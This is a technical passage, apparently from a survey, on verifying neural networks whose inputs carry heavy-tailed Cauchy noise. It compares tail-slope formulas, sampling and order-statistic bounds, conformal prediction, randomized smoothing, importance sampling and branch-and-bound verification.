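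This is evidence that the Cauchy formula produces a useful confidence score, but the images contained no Cauchy noise. In the supplement, Petersen and colleagues also train networks with Cauchy propagation and test them on images with Gaussian noise and on images designed to mislead them. No one has tested how closely the method predicts the output distribution when the input is Cauchy.

### One large input

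With Cauchy noise, a very large output usually comes from one very large input, which probabilists call *the principle of a single big jump*. The probability that input j exceeds its centre by more than t is about γⱼ/(πt), while the probability that two independent inputs are both that far out is of order 1/t², which is negligible by comparison when t is large. If two standard Cauchy inputs add up to 2,000, for example, one of them is probably near 2,000. Gaussian noise is light-tailed, and *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) explains that light-tailed variables with a large sum tend to contribute equally. If two standard Gaussian inputs add up to 20, both are probably near 10.

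To find the tail of the output, we therefore only need to know how the network responds when one input becomes huge and the others stay near their centres. Hein and colleagues prove that a ReLU network eventually stays in one linear region along any ray from the origin, so its slope in each direction along an axis becomes constant. Let sⱼ⁺ be the rate at which the output eventually rises as input j moves towards +∞, and sⱼ⁻ the rate at which it eventually rises as input j moves towards −∞. Either rate can be negative.

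These slopes are easy to compute. Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers*, note that as n grows, f(nx)/n approaches the output of the same network with all its biases removed. Running this bias-free network with input j set to 1 and all other inputs set to 0 gives sⱼ⁺, and setting input j to −1 instead gives sⱼ⁻. A network with d inputs needs 2d such runs.

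Input j pushes the output above a large y if it moves more than y/sⱼ⁺ upwards or y/sⱼ⁻ downwards, as long as the slope in question is positive. Adding these probabilities gives

P(f(X) > y) ≈ (1/(πy)) Σⱼ γⱼ [max(0, sⱼ⁺) + max(0, sⱼ⁻)]

If the sum is positive, the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as y grows. The formula for symmetric alpha-stable noise with α below 2 is similar, but it raises y and each product of a scale and a positive slope to the power α, and it replaces 1/π with Γ(α)sin(πα/2)/π, where Γ is the gamma function.

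Lafon, Naveau and Fablet (2023), in *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes*, prove a related result for networks with several outputs. They wanted to generate realistic extremes, such as simultaneous floods along a river, by feeding heavy-tailed random numbers to a network. Their proof follows the extremes through the layers:

1. Extreme inputs lie close to the coordinate axes, because the inputs are independent.
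2. A weight matrix W turns a direction v into Wv, and drops it if Wv is zero.
3. A bias makes no difference far enough out.
4. A ReLU sets the negative components of a direction to zero.

A network with n inputs therefore produces extreme outputs along at most n directions. Lafon and colleagues' proof considers only the upper tail of each input, so the limit is 2n for Cauchy noise, which has two tails. They regard this limit as a serious weakness in a generator, since real floods do not follow a few fixed patterns. The limit is helpful for verification, because a finite list of directions is easy to check.

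The formula also handles neurons that share inputs, which the CF verifier of Pilipovsky and colleagues does not. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, the slopes s⁺ = 1 and s⁻ = −1 give the correct tail of γ/(πy). For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero, both slopes are zero.

### How far apart the two estimates can be

Let x be standard Cauchy noise, and consider

f(x) = 0.1x + 5·ReLU(x − 10)

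At the centre the ReLU is off and the slope is 0.1, so the local rule treats the output as Cauchy with centre 0 and scale 0.1. But beyond x = 10 the slope is 5.1 and the output is 5.1x − 50. The output exceeds 50 when x > 19.6, which has a probability of 1.6%.

| Threshold y | Local rule | Far-tail formula | True P(f > y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.064% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 0.0064% | 0.32% | 0.30% |
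| 5,000 | 0.00064% | 0.032% | 0.032% |

At y = 50, the local rule underestimates the probability by a factor of 25. As y increases, this factor approaches 51, the ratio of the two slopes. If the designer accepts a failure probability of at most 1%, the local rule passes a network whose true failure probability is higher. With standard Gaussian noise, the true probability of exceeding 50 is about 10⁻⁸⁵, so nobody would notice the error.

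The far-tail formula is not a bound either. At y = 50, it is too high by a factor of two because it ignores the constant −50. If that constant were +40, the formula would be too low. Including the constant makes the result exact for a single input once y is beyond the last kink, but with many inputs, the constants depend on the values of the other inputs.

The local rule can also overestimate the probability of large outputs. For example, the saturating network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never exceeds 1, but its linear version often does. The network's far slopes are both zero, which correctly indicates that its output has no heavy tail.

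Training may do little to control the far slopes, because few training inputs lie that far out. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes a test in which small networks had to learn that the output equals one of the inputs plus Gaussian noise. Each network was trained on 5,000 examples, with inputs drawn from Student's t distribution. ReLU and sigmoid networks both did well at 30 degrees of freedom, worse at 2 and very badly at 1, the Cauchy case. Mean squared error is a harsh measure here, since even a small slope error makes the expected squared error infinite under Cauchy input. But small slope errors do matter for the tail. With Cauchy inputs, slopes of 0.02 on 50 irrelevant inputs together contribute as much to the far tail as a slope of 1 on one relevant input.

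### Zero slopes and shared noise

When the sum in the far-tail formula is zero, the output may still exceed y. It only means that the probability falls faster than 1/y. For example, suppose a system has two sensors and acts on the lower reading. A ReLU network can compute this as

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The minimum falls if one reading becomes hugely negative, but it does not become huge if only one reading becomes hugely positive. The formula therefore gives zero for the upper tail. With independent standard Cauchy noise, the true probability that the minimum exceeds y is about 1/(πy)², or 0.001% at y = 100.

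This protection disappears if both sensors pick up the same noise. The minimum then exceeds 100 with probability 0.32%, about 300 times higher. The extremes now lie on the diagonal rather than on the axes, so the bias-free network must be run with both inputs equal to 1. Shared noise is plausible for neighbouring hydrophones that record the same shrimp snap, or for successive samples during a burst.

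*On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies how much dependence the single-big-jump principle can tolerate, and notes that the principle can fail when dependence is strong. Deo and Murthy have a more general result that allows some dependent inputs and also covers log-normal noise, but it is less precise because it describes the tail only on a logarithmic scale. For the network 0.1x + 5·ReLU(x − 10), it establishes that the probability falls roughly like 1/y. The local rule already gets that rate right, and Deo and Murthy's result would not reveal the factor of 51 that the local rule misses.

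### Which layers change the tail

A network with Lipschitz constant L can stretch a tail by a factor of at most L but cannot otherwise make it heavier, because its output moves at most L times as far as its input. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proves that a Lipschitz function of a light-tailed variable is light-tailed. It defines "heavy-tailed" broadly, as having an infinite MGF, so the result separates Gaussian from log-normal noise but does not distinguish log-normal from Cauchy. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2022) refines the result by tracking the tail index. For the invertible networks it studies, a Lipschitz map cannot lower the index of a power-law tail. If the map is also smooth and has no critical points, it cannot raise the index either.

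Both papers are about fitting a model to a target distribution, where a tail that the model cannot change is a problem. Safety networks are seldom invertible, so they can lighten a tail, as the saturating network and the minimum of two sensors do. Liang and colleagues also allow the tail index to differ between directions, which is useful when only some sensors are heavy-tailed. If one input has Cauchy noise and the rest have Gaussian noise, the far-tail formula contains only the terms for the Cauchy input.

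The table compares several operations on independent standard Cauchy inputs.

| Operation | Tail index of the output | P(output beyond ±100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.64% |
| ReLU | 1, upper tail only | 0.32% |
| Sigmoid | No tail | 0 |
| Product of two inputs | 1, with an extra logarithm | 2.3% |
| Square | 1/2 | 6.3% |

The far-tail formula covers max pooling and average pooling because both are piecewise linear. It also covers SiLU and GELU, two smooth alternatives to the ReLU, because their slopes far from zero match the ReLU's.

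Products and powers are not Lipschitz and can make the tail heavier. Dyszewski and Mikosch (2019), in *Homogeneous mappings of regularly varying vectors*, work with *regularly varying* variables, whose tails are a power of x times a factor that changes more slowly than any power. Raising such a variable to the power a divides its tail index by a, which explains the 1/2 for squares. For a product XY of independent non-negative variables, the result depends on Y. If Y has sufficiently light tails, then

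P(XY > x) ≈ E[Y^α]·P(X > x)

A gate between 0 and 1 that depends on separate inputs therefore keeps a Cauchy tail but multiplies it by the gate's average value. If X and Y are both magnitudes of Cauchy inputs, E[Y] is infinite, and XY has a heavier tail than either factor. For standard Cauchy inputs, P(XY > x) is close to (4/π²)(ln x + 1)/x for large x. Attention layers form products of this kind when they multiply pairs of linear functions of the input to get their raw scores.

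Sigmoid, tanh and softmax outputs are bounded, so they have no heavy tail. The local rule handles them badly because it replaces a bounded function with a straight line. Suppose a sigmoid's input has centre 10 and scale 1, and the system is safe if the output is above 0.5. The slope at 10 is 0.000045, so the rule gives a failure probability of 0.003%. The output actually falls below 0.5 whenever the input is negative, so the true failure probability is 3.2%, about 1,100 times higher.

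A bounded output can also be confidently wrong. Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the softmax confidence of a ReLU classifier approaches 100% along almost every ray from the origin. If one input is huge, the classifier predicts the class whose score has the largest far slope along that input's axis, whatever the other inputs contain. If two classes tie for the largest slope, the confidence need not approach 100%. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded, but a raw sensor reading may have no such limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class whose score dominates far from the training data. The classifier would then assign an extreme reading to that class instead of giving a confident wrong answer.

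Petersen and colleagues treat batch normalisation as a linear layer. This is correct after training, when the layer subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation, but during training it computes both from the current batch. If the batches contain Cauchy noise, the stored standard deviation depends mainly on the few largest values, and dividing by it can shrink the ordinary signal to almost nothing.

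Layer normalisation recomputes the mean and standard deviation across the features of each input, even after training. This removes the heavy tail, because with n features no normalised value can exceed √(n − 1) in magnitude. But one extreme feature can also nearly erase the differences among the others. If one of 784 features is enormous, its normalised value is about 28 and the rest are all close to −0.036, whatever they were before.

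## Guarantees from sampling, quantiles and ranks

The local rule and the far-tail formula give only estimates. To get a bound, we can run the network on random inputs and count the failures. Each run is either safe or unsafe, so the count is equally reliable for Gaussian and Cauchy noise. The guarantee is not strictly sound, because there is a small probability δ that an unlucky sample makes it wrong. But δ can be as low as one in 100,000 with little extra computation. Sampling requires a lot of computation only when the allowed failure probability is very small.

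### Counting failures

Let q be the true failure probability, and suppose that K of n independent runs fail. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

q ≤ K/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

K has a binomial distribution, which allows a tighter limit. The *Clopper–Pearson* upper limit is the largest failure probability q for which K or fewer failures have probability at least δ. If no run fails, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/n), or about ln(1/δ)/n.

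In the earlier example of a single neuron with Cauchy input, q is 3.2%, so about 317 of 10,000 runs typically fail. With 317 failures and δ = 10⁻⁵, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 5.6% on q, and Clopper–Pearson gives 4.0%. Only the Clopper–Pearson limit shows that the network meets a 5% requirement. Neither limit would change if a different noise distribution caused the same number of failures.

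In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) built a verifier on this principle called PROVERO, which treats the network as a black box and assumes only that the samples are independent. They calculate that distinguishing a failure probability of 10% from one of 10.1% with 99% confidence would take over 55 million runs, or more than 1,000 GPU-hours for a large image classifier. That figure comes from a loose version of the Chernoff bound, and Hoeffding's inequality reduces it to about 9 million runs. PROVERO tests hypotheses instead of estimating q, which in practice takes far fewer runs. Most networks are also not so close to the threshold, and about 230 runs are enough to distinguish 10% from 30%.

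### The whole distribution function

Counting failures answers one question about one safe set. The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz* (DKW) inequality covers every threshold at once. Let F be the distribution function of the output and F̂(y) the share of n sampled outputs that are at most y. Then

P(|F̂(y) − F(y)| > ε for some y) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single y, so covering all thresholds requires no extra samples. The bound does not depend on F, because stretching the output axis moves both curves sideways and leaves the largest vertical gap unchanged. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it requires 15,258 samples, whether the noise is Gaussian or Cauchy.

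With a heavy tail, the same error in probability corresponds to a wider range of outputs. With ε = 0.02, the estimate of the 95% quantile could be anywhere from the true 93% quantile to the true 97% quantile. That range is 1.48 to 1.88 for a standard Gaussian output and 4.5 to 10.6 for a standard Cauchy output. For quantiles above the 98% level, the inequality gives no finite upper limit for either distribution.

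*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the DKW inequality to extend statistical model checking, which estimates properties of a probabilistic system by simulating it. Earlier tools estimated only probabilities and means. In one test on a model with 17 billion states, 1,000 simulations put the mean of a non-negative quantity between 11.82 and infinity. The upper limit is infinite because arbitrarily large values could occur too rarely to appear in the sample. The same simulations put the 30% quantile between 10 and 11.

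They also obtain finite bounds on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), because they average the lowest values of a non-negative quantity, not the highest. All their intervals come from the same DKW band, so the intervals hold simultaneously without δ being divided among them.

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024), which shares four of its six authors with the characteristic-function paper, applies the inequality to neural networks. It calculates each output's signed distance to the boundary of the safe set, with negative distances inside the set and positive distances outside. The safety probability is the distribution function of this distance at zero. If the network fails the requirement, a quantile of the distance gives how much the set would have to grow for the network to pass.

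### A comparison that made sampling look bad

Pilipovsky and colleagues argue that sampling copes badly with Cauchy noise. Their evidence is a comparison with a method from Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*. That method looks for the largest r such that the output is at least r with probability 1 − p. It replaces this condition with a stricter one, that every sampled output must be at least r. This is called the *scenario approach*, and here the answer is simply the smallest sampled output. Anderson and Sojoudi show that it is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − δ if

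n ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/δ) + 1)

For p = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives n = 501. On the Cauchy network described earlier, the true 5% quantile of the output was −17.43 and the characteristic-function estimate was −22.67. Pilipovsky and colleagues ran the scenario method 500 times and got a best bound of −74.99 and an average bound of −3,297.92.

These numbers are what a Cauchy tail should produce. If the output falls below −y with probability proportional to 1/y, the quantile of −17.43 makes that probability about 0.87/y. The smallest of 501 outputs then has a median of about −630 and a mean of minus infinity, so its average over repeated trials does not converge. The average over 500 trials is typically about −3,200, close to the published figure, and would fall by about another 1,000 with each tenfold increase in the number of trials.

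The problem comes from using the most extreme sample. An *order statistic* is the sample at a given position after sorting. Order statistics further in from the extreme also give valid bounds. The r-th smallest output exceeds the true 5% quantile only if fewer than r samples fall at or below that quantile. The number that do is binomial with parameters n and 0.05, whatever the noise. With n = 501, the probability of six or fewer such samples is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the seventh-smallest output is a valid bound at the same δ.

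| Samples | Output used as the bound | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | Smallest | −630 |
| 501 | 7th smallest | −65 |
| 10,000 | 410th smallest | −21 |
| 100,000 | about 4,710th smallest | −18.5 |

The typical values assume that the tail stays proportional to 1/y. With 10,000 samples, the number that Pilipovsky and colleagues used for their ground truth, the bound is already closer to −17.43 than the characteristic-function estimate is. Unlike the estimate, it also comes with a guarantee. The seventh-smallest output has a finite mean and variance, because it falls below −y only if at least seven outputs do.

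The comparison also concerned a quantile, but the original question was whether the network is safe, and 501 samples were more than enough to answer that. The network's output is safe only 27.9% of the time, and a typical set of 501 samples shows that the safety probability is below about 37%, again with δ = 10⁻⁵.

Allowing some failures also helps good networks pass. The scenario method certifies a network only if none of the 501 runs fails. A network that fails 1% of the time easily meets a 5% requirement, but would pass this test only 0.7% of the time. If the test instead allows up to six failures, as the binomial calculation permits, the network passes about 76% of the time. A test that allows no failures needs only 225 runs.

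Anderson and Sojoudi's tests used uniform noise in a box, where the smallest sample is never far from the rest. On handwritten digits, they certified boxes up to nearly 50 times larger than PROVEN did. In a companion paper, *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (2020), they also look for a region, such as a ball, containing every sampled output. Under Cauchy noise, a single output would determine the size of that ball.

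SAVER includes both approaches, and its Cauchy example shows the same contrast. The network had four standard Cauchy inputs and two outputs, and Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues wanted a disc that would contain the output with probability 99.9%. The DKW method used 3,800,452 samples and gave a radius of 767, while the scenario method used only 12,510 samples but gave a radius of 16,221.

The DKW radius has a weaker guarantee than the paper reports. The disc contains 99.9% of the samples, but the paper allowed an error of 0.1 percentage points, so the guaranteed probability is 99.8%. To guarantee 99.9% with that margin, the disc would have to contain every sample, and its radius would probably be around 4 million. With the same 3.8 million samples, the binomial calculation gives a 99.9% guarantee for a disc that leaves out about 3,600 of them, and its radius would be about 810. Even with 12,510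 samples, the third-largest distance is a valid radius at 99.9% and would typically be about 3,600.

### Conformal prediction

All the methods so far require independent samples from the noise distribution. *Conformal prediction* needs only recorded data and an assumption weaker than independence. An engineer measures a network's error on n calibration examples, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − p), rounded up. The error on a new example is then no larger than this value with probability at least 1 − p.

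The proof uses only ranks, so it requires no assumptions about moments. If the n + 1 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − p.

This probability is an average over calibration sets. With 99 examples and p = 5%, the actual coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. An order-statistic bound limits the probability of drawing a set with coverage below the target to a chosen δ, but it needs independent samples.

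Exchangeability can also fail. Because shrimp snaps come in bursts, a calibration set recorded during a quiet period would give limits that are too narrow for a noisy one.

Heavy tails make the intervals long. *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* (Wang, 2026) shows that for noise with tail index α, the length grows like p^(−1/α) as p shrinks. Reducing p from 5% to 0.5% makes an interval ten times as long for Cauchy noise, but only 43% longer for Gaussian noise.

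The length also depends on how the interval splits p between its two ends. The usual method gives each end half. Wang finds that when only the upper tail is heavy, an equal split makes the interval up to 2^(1/α) times longer than necessary, which is a factor of two at α = 1. For example, the usual 95% interval for a single ReLU neuron, max(0, X), runs from 0 to 12.7, but an interval from 0 to 6.3 has the same coverage. Wang proposes choosing the split on separate data, which preserves the coverage guarantee.

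With too few calibration examples, at least one end of the interval is infinite. A finite two-sided interval requires n + 1 ≥ 2/p, or at least 1,999 examples for p = 0.1%.

Some applications need a separate guarantee for each end of a prediction interval, for example when overestimating a distance is more dangerous than underestimating it. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) provides this. In simulations, its intervals had more accurate error rates at each end than standard intervals, particularly for skewed and heavy-tailed data. However, their overall coverage guarantee is looser.

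Engineers might prefer a guarantee that holds for each particular input instead of on average over inputs. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) re-derives the known result that if a method gives such a guarantee for every possible distribution, its prediction sets have infinite expected length at any input value that has probability zero of occurring exactly. Every value of a continuous sensor reading has probability zero in this sense. Heavy tails are not the cause, because the result holds even when the actual noise is Gaussian.

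### Randomized smoothing

In *randomized smoothing*, the designer deliberately adds noise. The smoothed classifier runs the original classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The aim is to guarantee that this answer stays the same if an attacker changes the input by less than some radius. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the original classifier is correct on a share ρ of the noisy copies, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(ρ), where Φ⁻¹ is the standard Gaussian quantile function.

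The proof assumes nothing about the classifier except ρ. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, set out the general argument:

1. Changing the input by v shifts the centre of the noise by v.
2. The classifier is wrong on a region with probability 1 − ρ. In the worst case, this region lies where the shift increases the noise density by the largest factor. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.
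3. If the probability of the worst-case region is still below 1/2 after the shift, the smoothed answer cannot change.

This argument uses ratios of densities and no moments, so it also works for Cauchy noise. With one input, the worst-case region for Gaussian noise is everything beyond some threshold. For Cauchy noise the ratio of densities returns to 1 far from the centre, so the worst-case region is an interval around the shifted centre. The certified radius is

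γ(√c − 1/√c), where c = 1/tan(π(1 − ρ)/2)

The table compares this with Gaussian noise that has the same quartiles.

| Share of correct answers ρ | Radius with Gaussian noise | Radius with Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9γ | 2.1γ |
| 99% | 3.4γ | 7.9γ |
| 99.9% | 4.6γ | 25γ |

A high ρ is harder to achieve with Cauchy noise, even though Cauchy noise looks better in this table. Suppose the classifier is right whenever the noisy input is within 10γ of the original. With Cauchy noise, ρ is 93.7% and the radius is 2.8γ. With Gaussian noise, 100,000 samples would almost certainly contain no errors, which would show with 99.9% confidence that ρ is at least 99.993%. The radius would then be 5.7γ.

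In experiments, too, heavier tails did not help. Yang and colleagues found that power-law noise did no better than Gaussian noise against attacks limited by Euclidean length, and that uniform noise did best against attacks limited by the sum of the absolute changes. They matched the noise types by variance, so their comparison excluded noise with infinite variance. In *UniCR* (2022), which calculates certificates numerically, Gaussian noise gave the largest radius for most values of ρ.

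One result appears to require heavy tails. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) studies ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every pixel by up to ε. It proves that if noise protects every classifier against these attacks, then for 99% of the d pixels, the mean square of the noise must grow in proportion to d. It adds that if this noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, it must be heavy-tailed, in the broad sense that does not require infinite variance.

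Even in that sense, the description is misleading. Their theorem requires a large tail probability at only one distance, which a wide enough Gaussian provides, and they point out that Gaussian noise is almost optimal for this purpose. In practice, the noise has to be very large. To protect a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels against changes of 8 grey levels out of 255, at ρ = 99%, the Gaussian formula requires a standard deviation of about five times the full brightness range, which would leave little of the image intact.

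The scale of Cauchy noise would also have to grow like √d, because when an attacker shifts every pixel, each noisy pixel carries a little evidence of the shift, and the evidence accumulates over the image. More generally, Yang and colleagues prove that if a certificate uses only the class probabilities, no choice of noise can give a useful radius much larger than 1/√d against these attacks.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lets the amount of smoothing noise differ between pixels, and reports up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii. Its theorem also covers a power-law family of noise. For d inputs and noise of scale λ with tail index α, the certified limit on the sum of the absolute changes is (2dλ/α)(ρ − 1/2). The same formula applies when α ≤ 1, where the noise has no mean. *Certified Robustness under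 Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the likelihood-ratio argument to inputs that combine discrete parts, such as text, with continuous ones, such as images.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding samples can invalidate a smoothing certificate, even with Gaussian noise. This matters for heavy-tailed noise because people may want to discard the most extreme samples. If a filter discards 90% of the samples and 90% of the rest agree on a label, the usual formula would use ρ = 0.9, but only 9% of all the samples were both kept and given that label.

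In one example from Khilji and colleagues, a filter keeps a sample only if the classifier is more than 90% confident. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded samples in the total fixes this error and gives a radius of exactly 0.10 in this example. They also prove that the usual formula stays valid if the filter keeps exactly the samples in some convex region, such as a box. Their proof relies on the strong log-concavity of the Gaussian density, a property the Cauchy density does not have.

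A certified radius can also help with ordinary sensor noise, because the answer stays correct as long as the noise is smaller than the radius. For one sensor with Cauchy noise of scale s, a 99.9% guarantee needs a radius of about 637s.

### Very rare failures

Plain sampling requires many runs when the allowed failure probability is tiny. To certify a failure probability of one in a million with δ = 10⁻⁵, a network must complete 11.5 million runs without a failure. This is feasible for a small network but not for a slow simulation. In one of SAVER's examples, an aircraft taxied along a runway using a network's position estimates, and 381 runs took two hours. At that speed, 11.5 million runs would take almost seven years.

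*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by drawing inputs from a different density g, under which failures are common. Each failure at input x then counts as ψ(x)/g(x) instead of 1, where ψ is the true density. The average over all runs has expected value q.

For light-tailed noise, the standard choice of g is *exponential tilting*:

g(x) = exp(tx)ψ(x)/M(t)

Exponential tilting by t moves the mean of a standard Gaussian from 0 to t. For Cauchy noise, the moment generating function M(t) is infinite for every nonzero t, so the tilted density does not exist. Deo and Murthy note in their review of earlier work that most efficient importance samplers cannot handle log-normal or power-law tails for this reason.

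Heavy-tailed noise needs a different change of density. Suppose a network with one standard Cauchy input fails when X > c, so q is about 1/(πc). If the input is instead drawn from a Cauchy density g with scale c, a quarter of the runs fail, and each failure has a weight between 1/c and 2/c. About 320 runs then estimate q with a standard error of 10%, however small q is. Because the weights are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality also gives a rigorous upper limit on q. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and about 900 runs, this limit is typically 50% too high.

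*Hazard-rate twisting*, another method that Deo and Murthy describe, replaces exp(tx) with a power of the tail probability:

g(x) = (1 − θ)ψ(x)/P(X > x)^θ

This is a proper density for every θ between 0 and 1, and it has a heavier tail than ψ. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 10% standard error in the one-input example with q = 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 100 million |
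| Hazard-rate twisting | about 1,850 |
| Cauchy density with scale c | about 320 |

In a network with many inputs, increasing the scale of every input at once works badly, because each input that takes an ordinary value can multiply the weight by as much as c. By the principle of a single big jump, it is better to pick one input at random for each run and increase only its scale. Deo and Murthy cite a mixture of this type from earlier research on sums of heavy-tailed variables. If half the runs leave all the scales unchanged, no weight can exceed 2, so Hoeffding's inequality still gives a valid bound. But with a limit of 2, the bound is no tighter than for plain sampling. A tighter bound requires proof that the weights are much smaller than 2 throughout the unsafe region.

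In 2006, Søren Asmussen and Dirk Kroese developed a method for sums that replaces part of the simulation with an exact calculation. It draws every variable except one, then computes the probability that the remaining variable is both the largest and large enough to push the sum over the threshold. The same idea works for ReLU networks because, with all inputs but one fixed, the output is a piecewise linear function of the remaining input, and the unsafe values of that input form finitely many intervals. The Cauchy distribution function gives the exact probability of each interval, however far out it is. Repeating this for each input and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of q.

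*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) applies rare-event simulation to neural networks. *Efficient rare-event simulation for the maximum of heavy-tailed random walks* (2008) is one of many papers on heavy tails in other systems. Combining the two approaches for a network with Cauchy inputs seems straightforward in principle.

All these methods need a formula for the noise density far beyond any recorded value. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) treats uncertainty about the input's tail as a separate problem and distinguishes between light and heavy tails. For heavy tails, this uncertainty can easily exceed the simulation error. Running more simulations would not reduce the factor of eleven found earlier for a tail index fitted to 1,000 readings.

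## Clipping the input and dividing up the input space

Real sensors saturate, so their noise has moments of every order, unlike Cauchy noise. Saturation therefore makes moment-based bounds valid, but the bounds then depend mostly on where the sensor saturates. It is more useful to divide the input space into pieces, prove that some are safe and others unsafe, and add up the probabilities of each group. This requires the distribution function of the noise but none of its moments.

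### Sensors that saturate

Suppose a sensor has standard Cauchy noise and reports anything beyond ±R as ±R. The clipped noise has a variance of about 4R/π − 1, as found earlier. Chebyshev's inequality therefore guarantees that at least 95% of values lie within √20 (about 4.5) standard deviations of zero.

| Clip level R | Standard deviation | Chebyshev's 95% interval | True 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
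| 100 | 11.2 | ±50 | ±12.7 |
| 1,000 | 35.7 | ±160 | ±12.7 |
| 10,000 | 113 | ±505 | ±12.7 |

Replacing a sensor that saturates at 100 with one that saturates at 10,000 makes the guarantee ten times worse, even though 99.4% of the readings stay the same. The guarantee is valid, but it depends more on the clip level than on the noise.

A low maximum is of limited help, because Chebyshev's interval is wider than the sensor's range when R is below about 25. In an 8-bit image with γ = 5, as in the image restoration tests, a mid-grey pixel can move by at most 127.5 grey levels (25.5γ) in either direction. Chebyshev's inequality gives an interval of ±125 grey levels, almost the whole range, while the true interval is ±64.

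Clipping also puts a probability of about 1/(πR) on each endpoint, so the clipped noise has no density. A verifier that requires a density can still handle it if the clipping becomes the network's first layer:

clip(x) = ReLU(x + R) − ReLU(x − R) − R

The input is then the raw Cauchy noise, which does have a density.

### Clipping and median filtering on purpose

An engineer can also clip readings to a range much narrower than the sensor's. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with independent standard Cauchy noise and weights of 1/28, the sum's 95% interval is ±356. Clipping each pixel's noise at ±10 changes only about 50 pixels per image but reduces the interval to about ±6.7, because bounded errors mostly cancel.

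However, software can only clip the whole reading, because it cannot separate the noise from the true value. Suppose the clip range runs from −10 to 10 and the true value is 10. The clipped reading can then never be too high, and on average it is 1.3 too low. Clipping also flattens genuine extremes, which is why the dolphin detector does not use it.

A median filter outputs an extreme value only if more than half the readings in its window are extreme in the same direction. The table shows the filter's effect on independent standard Cauchy noise when the signal is constant.

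| Window | P(beyond ±10) | P(beyond ±100) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6.3% | 0.64% |
| 3 readings | 0.59% | 0.0061% |
| 5 readings | 0.061% | 0.000064% |
| 9 readings (3 × 3 pixels) | 0.00073% | about 10⁻⁸% |

After a median filter over nine readings, the noise has a variance of 0.41. Chebyshev's 95% interval is ±2.9 and the true one is ±1.3, about the same ratio as for a Gaussian. Moment-based methods can therefore work reasonably well after a median filter, regardless of the level at which the sensor saturates.

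A median filter also removes fine detail. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 window, so the filter erases it. In a sound recording, the filter erases any click shorter than half the window but lets through a shrimp snap longer than that. Neighbouring outputs also use some of the same readings, so the filtered noise is no longer independent. A verifier that assumes independent inputs should therefore take the raw readings and treat the filter as part of the network, which is possible because a ReLU network can compute a median exactly.

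### Adding up the probabilities of boxes

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, present an algorithm called PV that divides the input space into boxes. It starts with a single undecided box, the whole input space, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Compute lower and upper limits on the network's output over each box.
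3. If the limits prove that a box is entirely safe, add its probability to the lower bound on the safety probability. If they prove that it is entirely unsafe, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Split each remaining box in two and return the halves to the list.

For step 2 they use CROWN, a method that encloses the output between two linear functions of the input.

The boxes may be unbounded. PV splits an interval that is infinite in both directions at zero, and splits [a, ∞) at 2a or 1, whichever is larger. Sixteen doublings from 1 reach 65,536, and a standard Cauchy variable falls outside ±65,536 with probability below 0.001%. A standard Gaussian needs three doublings to get below that probability, so the Cauchy's heavy tail adds only about a dozen splits on each side.

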